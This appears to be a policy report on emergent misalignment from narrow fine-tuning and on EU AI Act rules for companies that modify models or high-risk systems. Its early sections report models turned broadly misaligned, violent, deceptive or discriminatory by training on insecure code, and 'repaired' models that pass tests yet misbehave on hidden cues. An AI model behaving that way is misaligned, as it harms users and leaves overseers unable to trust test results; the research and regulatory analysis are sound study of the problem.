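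The leading explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model can already imitate. During pre-training, a model learns from text by and about all sorts of people, including villains. A villain is more likely than a conscientious assistant to hand over insecure code without saying that it is insecure. Fine-tuning can therefore make insecure code more probable by making the whole model slightly more like a villain, which also changes its answers on other subjects.

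Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into many patterns called features, to find features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad answers. The most influential one responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned versions reduced misalignment.

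Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. They produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by strengthening single features. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. These results are good evidence that such features can cause misalignment, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning always works through them.

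Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, emphasise that a model learns to be generally misaligned more easily than it learns to misbehave on a single subject. This fits well with the first explanation, since a character already present in the model would be one reason why general misalignment is easy to learn. The reinforcement learning results of Wang and colleagues are also consistent with that explanation. A score contains far less information than a full written answer, yet rewarding bad answers was enough to make o3-mini, a reasoning model, broadly misaligned.

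A third idea is that the model responds to the intent implied by its training data. In the original study, the effect mostly disappeared when the training examples presented the same insecure code as teaching material. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment by Dickson on open-weight models in which the teaching version still scored significantly worse than the unmodified model. Domingues and colleagues think the explanations can't yet be tested against each other, because the evidence for each comes from different models, data and training settings.

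In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning, and could predict from it how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. If that works for commercial models, a developer deciding what to retest could find out before fine-tuning which old results were most at risk of no longer holding.

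### When the effect is weak or absent

Fine-tuning on insecure code has little effect on many models' behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on insecure code and compared each with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. They trained each pair twice, with different random seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned both times, and three others did once. One test prompt asked the model to finish a sentence about being betrayed by a trusted person. The DeepSeek copy trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun.

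Both of the consistently affected models have more than 200 billion weights, and Schreiber and Goldstein concluded that larger models are more susceptible. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, but the largest model they tested has 70 billion weights, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to. Small models can still be affected, since Turner and colleagues produced the effect in one with only half a billion weights, using different training data.

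The training data seems to matter more than the size. When Schreiber and Goldstein switched the data from insecure code to reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned. They also cite Chua and colleagues, who found that one model, Qwen3-32B, showed no misalignment after training on insecure code but about 42% after training on bad medical advice. Part of the difference may come from the test, since its questions about harm and safety are closer to medicine than to programming.

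A low rate of misalignment doesn't always mean that a model's behaviour is unchanged. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) describes misalignment in the Qwen2.5-32B family that was rare but covered a broad range of subjects. Domingues and colleagues found that training on insecure code produced an average score of 0.00 across eight models on the eight original questions, but a separate test showed a clear increase in discriminatory answers.

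*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. The paper suggests that some of the measured effect reflects quirks of the datasets and tests. If so, the problem may be less severe than it appears, but inherited safety claims would be harder to defend, because a developer can't easily argue that a change is harmless if trivial details of the data determine the outcome.

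### Can developers prevent it or undo it?

One simple defence is to stop training earlier. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during fine-tuning and looked for the last copy that showed no significant misalignment. On average, that copy had already learned 93% of the insecure coding task. GPT-4o users can't save such copies, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead reduced that model's learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the task performance.

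Stopping early worked much less well for medical advice. Misalignment appeared early, and no stopping point avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. Zhang and colleagues tried several learning schedules but found no strong run that fitted the narrow task equally well and had better broad alignment.

Another defence is to dilute the harmful training data with ordinary data. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on narrow sets of harmful advice mixed with an equal amount of ordinary chat data. Five showed negligible misalignment, but the sixth, which had learned risky financial advice, misbehaved 18% of the time.

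A developer can also repair a model after fine-tuning has made it misaligned. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had been trained on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well. Repair may be harder than these results suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* initially found similarly quick repairs, but differences in the length of the training answers largely explained them. Repair can also be partial. In one example from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), which studied a model that handles images, harmless training reduced the misalignment score of an answer only from 95 to 55.

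A more serious problem is that a repaired model can look better than it is. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines three methods: diluting the bad training data with good data, training on good examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting, which adds instructions to the training data so that the model associates the bad behaviour with those instructions. All three can produce models that pass the standard tests but become broadly misaligned when a particular cue appears in the conversation, and the paper reports that such cues are hard to predict. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model, sees misalignment, adds good data and reruns the test that caught the problem. A pass shows that the company has fixed the behaviour on that test, but it is much weaker evidence about the many situations the test leaves out.

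### Small changes can also add abilities

Many safety claims, such as the claim that Opus 4.1 could not substantially help a weapons programme, depend on what a model can't do. Modifying the model can make such a claim false even if the model refuses as often as before, because a legitimate improvement may also be useful for causing harm.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared a range of such improvements on a single scale. They asked how much more computation a developer would have needed in the original training to get the same gain. If a model trained with $C$ FLOP performs as well after the improvement as an unimproved model trained with $C'$ FLOP, then

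$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

Toolformer, for example, fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion weights to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. The fine-tuned model beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and took about 20 times as much computation to train. The gain was therefore equivalent to at least a 20-fold increase in training computation, while the fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much computation as the original training.

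| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: several tools | Over 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| WebGPT: a web browser | Over 13 | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 | None | 10 times as high |
| Generating 100 answers and picking the best with a trained checker | Over 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times as high |
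| InstructGPT: training on examples and human preferences | Over 3,900 for following instructions, none on many other tests | About 0.31% | Unchanged |

The gains apply to particular tests, and Davidson and colleagues warn against reading them as general improvements. They ran no experiments and put little confidence in any single estimate. But their estimates together suggest that most of the changes they examined improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training computation would. The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

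The numbers also predate today's models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, so they are a poor guide to how much these models gain from longer reasoning or better tools. It is probably still true that a customer who could never afford to train a leading model may be able to add abilities that its developer did not test. Davidson and colleagues suggest leaving a safety margin for this, so that protective measures start before a model reaches the level of ability its developer considers dangerous.

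Fine-tuning can also reduce abilities. Of the eight models Domingues and colleagues tested, two lost about six percentage points on average across tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. This makes misalignment harder to measure, because a model that has become worse at answering may give false or confused answers even if its tendency to deceive has not changed.

### How much training does it take?

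In the insecure code experiment of Schreiber and Goldstein, each model saw 5,400 examples in 43 rounds of adjustment. Assume, for illustration, that an example contains 500 fragments of text. The run then used 2.7 million fragments. Compared with pre-training the same model on a trillion fragments, the fine-tuning took

$$\frac{2.7 \times 10^{6}}{10^{12}} \approx \frac{1}{370{,}000}$$

of the computation. EU guidance on who counts as the provider of a modified model uses a threshold of one third. Yet this tiny amount of training lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's alignment score by about three points out of ten in one run and more than four in the other, relative to the copy that had learned from secure code. That copy had trained on just as many examples. Counting FLOP could not have told the two apart.

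The amount of training doesn't predict the effect within a single run either. In one of the DeepSeek runs, the model had learned 93% of the insecure-code task after eight rounds without becoming measurably misaligned. Its alignment then deteriorated sharply, although it had little of the task left to learn.

Domingues and colleagues provide the widest comparison between models. They gave all eight the same training on 13 flawed datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. For each behaviour they compared the rate before fine-tuning, $r$, with the rate afterwards, $r'$, and calculated the increase as a share of the largest increase possible:

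$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}.$$

A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now misbehaves every time. If a model deceived in half of the test cases before fine-tuning and in three quarters afterwards, the value would be 0.5.

The averages ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B down to 0.001, almost no effect, for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral's figure may be somewhat inflated, because it was one of the two models that lost ability. The researchers checked that Qwen's training had worked, and suspect that the adapter could change only part of the model, which has an unusual architecture. If so, another fine-tuning method might affect it more. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so some of the differences could be chance.

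A low average can hide a large change in one behaviour. Gemma-4-31B had the second-lowest average, 0.079, and its results for hallucination, sycophancy, discrimination and help with weapons of mass destruction hardly changed, but its figure for deception was 0.425. A developer with these results could reasonably argue for keeping the old evidence about weapons, but would need to assess deception again.

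## When does EU law treat a company that modifies a model as its provider?

A company that fine-tunes another company's AI model rarely takes on the main legal duties for the result under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission expects it to do so only if the change significantly alters the model. The main sign of this, for the Commission, is that the modification used more than a third as much computation as the original training. The fine-tuning experiments that altered models' behaviour on unrelated subjects used a tiny fraction of that amount.

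The main duties for a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks, fall on its provider. Every provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act classes the most capable models as having systemic risk, and presumes this for any model whose training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

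### How a modifier can become a provider

The Act deals with modified models only briefly. Recital 97, in its preamble, states that general-purpose models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models". Article 3(3) defines a provider as anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) concludes from these two passages that a company can become a provider by modifying a model. But the Act doesn't specify how much modification it takes. Read literally, the Act might treat a shop that fine-tunes a chatbot on its returns policy as a provider.

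The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) treat a downstream modifier, a company that alters a model made by another, as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An "indicative criterion" for this is that the modification uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original model. The Commission started from general EU guidance on products, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type.

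The guidelines set out the reading of the Act that the European Commission will enforce, but they aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The word "indicative" also leaves room for exceptions, and the Commission insists that each case needs its own assessment. However, the Commission states the rule more firmly in its published answers to common questions, saying that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they exceed the one-third threshold. A company below the threshold could reasonably take that as an assurance that it won't be treated as a provider.

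Many customers fine-tune a model by uploading examples to the developer's online service, and the developer's computers do the training. It can then be unclear whether the customer or the developer has modified the model. The Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding this. A customer that never holds the weights may therefore not count as a modifier, even if it chose all the training data.

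### Working out the threshold

Suppose the original training took $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. The threshold is then

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 5 \times 10^{26} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

This is about 17 times the amount of compute at which the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk. A company that spent $1.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP training a model from scratch would have all the duties of a systemic-risk provider. If it spent the same amount improving someone else's $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP model, it would be below the threshold for being treated as the modified model's provider, although that model would probably be more capable than the one trained from scratch.

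The threshold has a simple interpretation in terms of data. Suppose a model has $N$ weights, its developer trained it on $D$ fragments of text and the modifier trains it on another $d$. By the rule of thumb of six FLOP per weight for each fragment, the modifier exceeds the threshold when

$$6Nd > \tfrac{1}{3} \times 6ND, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad d > \tfrac{D}{3}.$$

The number of weights cancels out, so for ordinary training the test is roughly whether the modifier used a third as much text as the original developer. If the developer used 15 trillion fragments, the modifier would need 5 trillion. The insecure code experiment used perhaps 2.7 million. The test fits reinforcement learning less well, because much of the computation goes into generating attempts at a task.

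The developer may not have disclosed how much computation the original training took. If the modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. For a model with systemic risk, this is one third of $10^{25}$ FLOP, or about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$. For other general-purpose models, it is one third of $10^{23}$ FLOP, or about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$. The Commission uses $10^{23}$ FLOP here because it generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than that and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

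These substitutes can be much stricter than the ordinary threshold. For the $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP model, the threshold falls from $1.7 \times 10^{26}$ to $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which is fifty times lower. Suppose a company fine-tunes this model with $10^{25}$ FLOP, 2% of the original amount. That is far below the ordinary threshold, but if the company doesn't know the original figure, it is three times over the substitute threshold and becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk. In effect, the Commission assumes that an original model whose training compute is unknown used the minimum that would normally put it in its class, so the larger the original really was, the wider the gap between the two thresholds.

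The modifier therefore has good reason to estimate the original model's training compute. It can multiply the number of chips the developer used by their speed, their average utilisation and the length of the training run. For an open-weight model, it can count the weights and needs only the amount of training text to make an estimate. The Commission accepts estimates that the company believes to be accurate within 30%. If the estimate is $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, the true figure could be between $3.5 \times 10^{26}$ and $6.5 \times 10^{26}$, and the threshold between about $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ and $2.2 \times 10^{26}$. Hardly any modifier today will come close enough to the threshold for this to matter.

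For a model with systemic risk, the Commission's total includes computation used to generate private training data, even samples that the company later discarded. It excludes safety testing, failed experiments whose results the company discarded, and the training of a "teacher" model in distillation, where one model learns from the outputs of another. A modifier could therefore use a stronger model as a teacher without counting the computation used to train the teacher.

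System prompts, tools and longer reasoning don't count toward the one-third threshold, because none of them involves training. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls the threshold directly relevant to companies that build agents on other companies' models. An agent developer that only connects a model to a browser and a code editor will never reach it, no matter how much more the agent can do than the model alone.

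### When several small changes add up

The Commission gives no rule in its section on downstream modifiers for adding several modifications together. Suppose the original training took $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, so the threshold is $10^{26}$ FLOP. Four companies modify the model in turn, each starting from the previous company's version and using $9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Each company stays below the threshold, but the final version has had $3.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP of additional training, more than the original training used.

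The result is more extreme if "the original model" means the version that each company received. The second company would start from a model with $3.9 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP behind it, and its threshold would rise to $1.3 \times 10^{26}$. If each of $n$ companies adds a share $r$ of the computation already used, the total after the last one is

$$C_n = C_0(1+r)^n.$$

With $r = 0.3$ and four companies, the total is almost 2.9 times the original, and still no company has crossed the threshold.

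A single company could also split a large project into several smaller ones. The Commission would have a strong case for treating these as one modification, especially if the company had planned them together. The same reasoning would be harder to apply to four unconnected companies, because the last might have made only a modest change and might know nothing about the earlier ones. The Commission could still use its underlying test to argue that the model had changed significantly, but the guidelines don't settle whether to measure that change from the first model or from the latest version. The FAA avoids this problem for aircraft by keeping a running total of related changes since the last update to newer rules.

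### What a new provider must do

Under recital 109, the general duties of a modifier that becomes a provider cover only the modification. The modifier adds information about its changes to the existing documentation, and its copyright policy and summary of training content need to cover only the data it used itself. A modifier based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU. A modifier that releases its version free of charge under an open-source licence, with public weights, is exempt from the documentation requirements and from appointing a representative, unless the model has systemic risk.

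The Commission states no such limit on the duties for systemic risk. If the original model had systemic risk and the modifier becomes the provider of the new version, the Commission presumes that the new version has it too. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks of the new version meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The modifier can argue that its version should not be classified as having systemic risk because it is not among the most advanced models. It can't use safeguards to avoid the classification, because the Commission regards them as ways to manage the risk, not as evidence that the risk is absent.

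The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules, was more explicit in an earlier draft. Its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, from April 2025, stated that the systemic-risk duties "are not limited to the modification" and that the modifier would have to assess the risks of the modified model anew, taking account of any information available about the original. The final guidelines omit this passage but don't replace it with a narrower duty. A full assessment remains the more natural reading, because what a model can do after fine-tuning depends on what it could do before. For example, a modifier that taught a model to run laboratory equipment couldn't judge the danger without considering the model's existing knowledge of biology.

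The law would treat a modifier above the threshold much like a company with a new product. The modifier could use the original developer's tests as evidence, but would have to make its own argument that they still apply. A modifier below the threshold has no such duty under the rules for models, but it may have other duties if its product is a high-risk AI system, for which the Act has a separate test of modification.

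### Why the Commission chose a relative threshold

The AI Office first proposed fixed amounts of computation. Under the April 2025 draft, a modifier would have taken on the general duties after using about $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, and the systemic-risk duties after using about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP on a model that already had systemic risk. Each amount was one third of the threshold for the corresponding class of model. The AI Office then planned to set the threshold for general-purpose models at $10^{22}$ FLOP.

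The final guidelines tie the threshold to the original model instead because, according to the Commission, a fixed amount of compute would treat large and small models differently. Suppose two companies fine-tune on the same 10 billion fragments of text, one using a model with a billion weights and the other a model with a trillion. By the usual rule of thumb, they need about $6 \times 10^{19}$ and $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP respectively. Under the draft, only the company with the larger model would have become a provider, even though the Commission would regard the two modifications as the same.

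California's legislature had earlier passed a bill, SB 1047, that also included a compute threshold for fine-tuning, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

The table shows how much computation a modifier could use before taking on each set of duties. The figures for the final guidelines assume that the modifier knows the size of the original model.

| Original training | Duties | April 2025 draft | Final guidelines |
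|---|---|---|---|
| $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, no systemic risk | General | $3.3 \times 10^{21}$ | $3 \times 10^{24}$ |
| $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, no systemic risk | Systemic risk | $1 \times 10^{24}$ | $3 \times 10^{24}$ |
| $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, systemic risk | General | $3.3 \times 10^{21}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{26}$ |
| $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, systemic risk | Systemic risk | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{26}$ |

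For the larger model, the threshold for the general duties rose 50,000-fold. Equal treatment doesn't require a threshold this high, since 1% of the original computation would treat models of different sizes as equally as one third does. The Commission gives little argument for choosing one third beyond its expectation that a change of this size will be significant.

The Commission also dropped a safeguard for models just below the systemic-risk threshold. If a company adds $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to a model that took $9 \times 10^{24}$, the total is $1.1 \times 10^{25}$, above the $10^{25}$ threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The AI Office had proposed making the modifier responsible in such cases, because the original developer would not have had to assess the smaller model's systemic risk. Under the final guidelines, the modifier normally isn't a provider, because it used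 only 22% of the original compute. The Commission could argue that crossing the threshold is itself a significant change in systemic risk, but the guidelines don't address this case.

The Commission intended the rule to apply to few modifiers. In the draft guidelines, the AI Office assumed that no downstream modification yet changed systemic risk significantly, and that few or none were large enough to meet the threshold for such a change. In the final guidelines, the Commission still expected few modifications to reach the new threshold, which it described as "primarily forward-looking". It also said the high threshold supports innovation, because the vast majority of developers can build on existing models without becoming providers.

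### Does computation measure the right thing?

One objection is that the amount of computation is a poor guide to whether a modification is dangerous. The Commission argues that a modification above the threshold can be expected to change a model significantly. Even if this is true, smaller modifications can also change a model significantly, as happened in the insecure code experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1.

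A lower threshold wouldn't solve this, because any threshold low enough to cover the training on insecure code would also cover the harmless training on secure code, along with almost every company that fine-tunes a model. The Commission would have far more providers to supervise, and most of them would have done nothing to increase the risk.

The Commission also justifies the threshold by arguing that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how a modification above it will change the systemic risk, so the modifier should assess that risk. This suggests that the developer can foresee the effects of modifications below the threshold and allow for them in its own assessment. It can foresee some of them, for instance by fine-tuning its own model to remove refusals and then testing what the model can do. But it can't try every dataset, and researchers did not expect fine-tuning on insecure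 code to have such broad effects.

Other critics doubt whether regulators can rely on compute figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) objects to the $10^{25}$ FLOP line because no regulator can independently check the computation that companies report or confirm that they have disclosed every relevant training run. This problem affects both figures that the one-third test needs, the original developer's and the modifier's. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that existing thresholds count training and attach no duties to the computation a model uses when it runs. It cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who list several ways to build a highly capable model without reaching a training threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and letting a model compute for longer when it answers.

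The Commission concedes that training compute is "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but defends using it because a company can estimate it before training starts and so know in advance whether it will have extra duties. If the duties depended on how dangerous the finished model was, the company might have to test the model just to learn whether testing was required. The AI Office also considered benchmarks, but judged them not yet mature enough to classify models reliably. These are good reasons for using compute to decide which companies must file documents, but weaker ones for using it to decide who must check a model for danger. A short set of automated safety tests is a small burden compared with finding out too late that a model has changed.

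Another reply is that the threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat a company as a provider under the underlying test if its small modification clearly increased systemic risk. That power could be valuable in a flagrant case, such as a company deliberately training a leading open-weight model to help with biological weapons. It would help much less with accidents, because a company that has unknowingly weakened a model's refusals has no reason to think the exception applies to it, especially after the Commission's assurance that only modifications above the one-third threshold count.

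### Rules aimed at risk

A few months before the Commission published its guidelines, Williams and colleagues set out three ways to deal with modified models. Policymakers could regulate modifiers directly, require the original developers to reduce the risks from modification, or rely on voluntary guidance and clearer liability law. Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance for both modifiers and original developers, and including some such requirements in any regulation of original developers. They also recommend that governments monitor modifiers and be ready to impose targeted duties on those who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

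Williams and colleagues argue for starting with the original developers because there are relatively few of them and they have more resources. A developer could restrict how customers use its fine-tuning service, or refuse certain training data. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this approach could make developers too restrictive, and that a regulator might be unable to intervene directly if a developer's precautions failed. Such restrictions also seem unlikely to work for open-weight models, since anyone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune them without the developer's help.

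They would directly regulate a small group of modifiers, selected by criteria that ideally identify those likely to increase risk to an unacceptable level. These companies might have to test their versions for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents. By contrast, the Commission's approach can make a company a provider for a large but harmless modification, but usually does not for a small and dangerous one.

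It is hard to write criteria that a company can apply before it has tested anything. Deliberate removal of safeguards would be a fairly clear criterion, because the company knows what it is trying to do. But it wouldn't be enough, because Qi and colleagues found that training on harmless, everyday instructions also weakened refusals. To catch such cases, a regulator would probably need to ask many more companies for a small amount of testing and reserve the heavier duties for those with worrying results. Williams and colleagues warn that regulation can burden small companies disproportionately, so the tests would have to be cheap.

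*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* argues that unclear definitions of "model" and "system" leave companies uncertain about who has the provider's duties when components come from different sources. For instance, a company that removes a filter for dangerous requests may have changed only the system around the model, even though the public can now get answers that the original developer had blocked. The one-third test doesn't help here, because removing a filter takes no training.

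### Could the thresholds change?

The Commission has promised to review the guidelines when experience or technology makes it necessary. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* lists guidelines on general-purpose AI dated 18 July 2026, but this is probably a misprint for 18 July 2025, the date of the original guidelines, rather than a revision. The EU did amend the AI Act in July 2026. According to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*, the amendment postponed many rules for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose models.

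A change to the $10^{25}$ FLOP threshold is more likely. France and Germany pushed to raise it (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, MLex, 2025). An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). By April, however, the Commission had not committed to an update, even though tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

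Raising the line would also raise the threshold for modifiers who don't know how much computation the original training took, because their threshold is one third of the line. If the line were $10^{26}$ FLOP, as some experts have recommended, their threshold would rise to $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. For the $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP model, a modifier who knew the original figure would still have a threshold of $1.7 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, which would then be five times as high as the threshold for a modifier who didn't, instead of fifty times.

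## When is a change to a high-risk AI system a substantial modification?

The Commission's one-third threshold applies to models. For high-risk AI systems, the AI Act has a separate test that does not depend on the amount of computation. The result depends heavily on what the provider planned for when it first assessed the system.

A system is the product a company builds around one or more models, with instructions, filters, tools and a user interface. The same language model can be part of both a website that writes birthday poems and a program that ranks job applicants, but only the ranking program is likely to be a high-risk system.

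Most high-risk systems are classed that way because Annex III of the Act lists their intended use as sensitive, in areas such as recruitment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. A system can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under other EU safety laws, as many medical devices do. In either case, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment before release to check that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. These requirements won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so for now the rules on modification can only be tested on hypothetical cases.

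### What the definition requires

Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems at the University of Regensburg, examines these rules in CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper for a Brussels think tank. Under Article 3(23), a change to a system is a substantial modification if it meets all of these conditions:

- It happens after the provider has put the system on the market or into service.
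- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

The size of the change isn't one of the conditions. A provider could rebuild much of a system without making a substantial modification if it had planned the work and assessed the consequences beforehand. Even a small change can qualify if it was unplanned. For example, training a recruitment system's model on insecure code could easily affect the system's compliance, because such training made models more discriminatory in tests by Domingues and colleagues.

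The meaning of "affects" is less clear. Under the CERRE paper's interpretation, a change can affect compliance if it alters how well the system meets a requirement, for example by shifting its accuracy between groups of people. Both improvements and deteriorations might therefore count. Schnurr suggests that the official guidance should base the test on whether performance, bias or robustness has changed significantly, which would at least exclude trivial differences.

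The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A provider could therefore change the purpose by rewriting its sales materials, without changing the software. Schnurr thinks that changing the purpose from one use listed in Annex III to another can be presumed to be a substantial modification. He finds it much harder to classify a change that widens the purpose within a single listed use.

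### Who has to assess the modified system?

After a substantial modification, the law treats the result as a new system, and Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment. The criterion for substantial modification comes from EU product law, and under the Commission's general guidance on that law, a manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests or produce new documents for any aspect that the modification doesn't affect.

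The duty falls on whoever made the change. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list three ways a customer, distributor or other outside company can take on a provider's duties under Article 25. It can put its own name on a high-risk system, make a substantial modification to one, or change the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

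A company can change a system's purpose without training anything. In one of the CERRE paper's examples, a company licenses a general-purpose chat system and writes a template that feeds it a job description and a batch of CVs. The system returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. This makes the company the provider of a high-risk recruitment system, although it would not count as the provider of the underlying model.

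The outcome is less clear if the company gives the chat system to all its staff as a general assistant. People in the personnel department still rank applicants themselves, but some use the assistant to summarise CVs, and a few ask it for tables comparing the candidates' skills. Nobody decided to build a recruitment system. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users of chat systems into providers. He also thinks Article 25 fits badly with AI agents, which might do high-risk work as one step in a larger task that no one had classed as high-risk.

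The original provider keeps some duties after someone else becomes the provider. In June 2026 Schnurr complained that the AI Act left the extent of these duties open. A month later *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act, made them more specific. The original provider must supply technical documentation, tell the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes", and give it targeted access for testing. A provider that fails to do so can now be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to Legal 500.

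An original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. But the amended Article 25 also requires companies that supply models, tools or components for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the help they will give, and this requirement has no matching exception. A supplier that forbids high-risk uses may therefore still have to help a customer that ignores the ban.

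Schnurr also finds no direct duty on a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider about the change. The provider may therefore never learn that someone is applying its test results to a system it has not seen.

### Changes planned in advance

Some systems keep learning after release, for instance from users' feedback. If each adjustment could be a substantial modification, selling them would be impractical. Article 43(4) therefore exempts changes that the provider determined in advance, assessed in the initial conformity assessment and described in the technical documentation. The exemption applies only while the system stays within the documented limits.

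The definition has a similar effect for systems that don't learn in this way, because a change that the provider foresaw in the initial assessment can't be a substantial modification. Schnurr points out that the provider therefore has a strategic choice about how much to include in that assessment.

A hypothetical vendor of recruitment software could assess only the version it is about to sell. That would take less work, but any later update that affects accuracy or bias might require a new assessment. The vendor could instead assess a range of versions. It might declare that it will retrain the system every month on applications of the same kind, and release the result only if accuracy stays above 85% and the shortlisting rates of men and women stay within three percentage points of each other. It would need more evidence at the start, but could then release these monthly updates without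 a new assessment.

The choice also affects the vendor's customers. A retailer can retrain the system and remain a user if the assessment covers retraining by the customer. Otherwise, retraining might make the retailer the provider, with all of a provider's duties. A vendor can save itself work by assessing very little, but this leaves its customers at risk of becoming providers.

A vendor might also describe its plans so vaguely that they cover almost anything. For most systems listed in Annex III, nobody outside the company has to approve the plan before release. According to the European Union, only the biometric systems on that list currently involve outside assessment bodies, so the vendor of a recruitment tool sets and checks its own limits. An authority can examine the documents later, but by then the vendor may have released several updates. A plan with numerical limits, like the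 one above, is much easier to check than a promise to "improve performance".

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar mechanism for medical software, called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the planned changes, how it will develop and test them, and the likely benefits and risks of the changes. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each one. The main difference from the European process for a recruitment tool is that a regulator reviews the plan in advance.

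### A recruitment tool and four ways to change it

Schnurr tests the definition on the case of a retailer that buys a system for screening job applications. The vendor has assessed the system only for ranking candidates for entry-level retail jobs against a defined list of skills. Later, the retailer's personnel department also uses it to judge existing employees for promotion. The department adds performance reviews and attendance records, which the vendor never used to train or validate the system, and a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates.

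Schnurr thinks this is probably a substantial modification, unless the initial assessment anticipated it. The system's purpose has changed from recruitment to promotion, and the new data and the video feature could each change its accuracy and risks. The retailer would become the provider and need to assess the modified system. Schnurr then varies the example one change at a time, but leaves open whether each version would count as a substantial modification.

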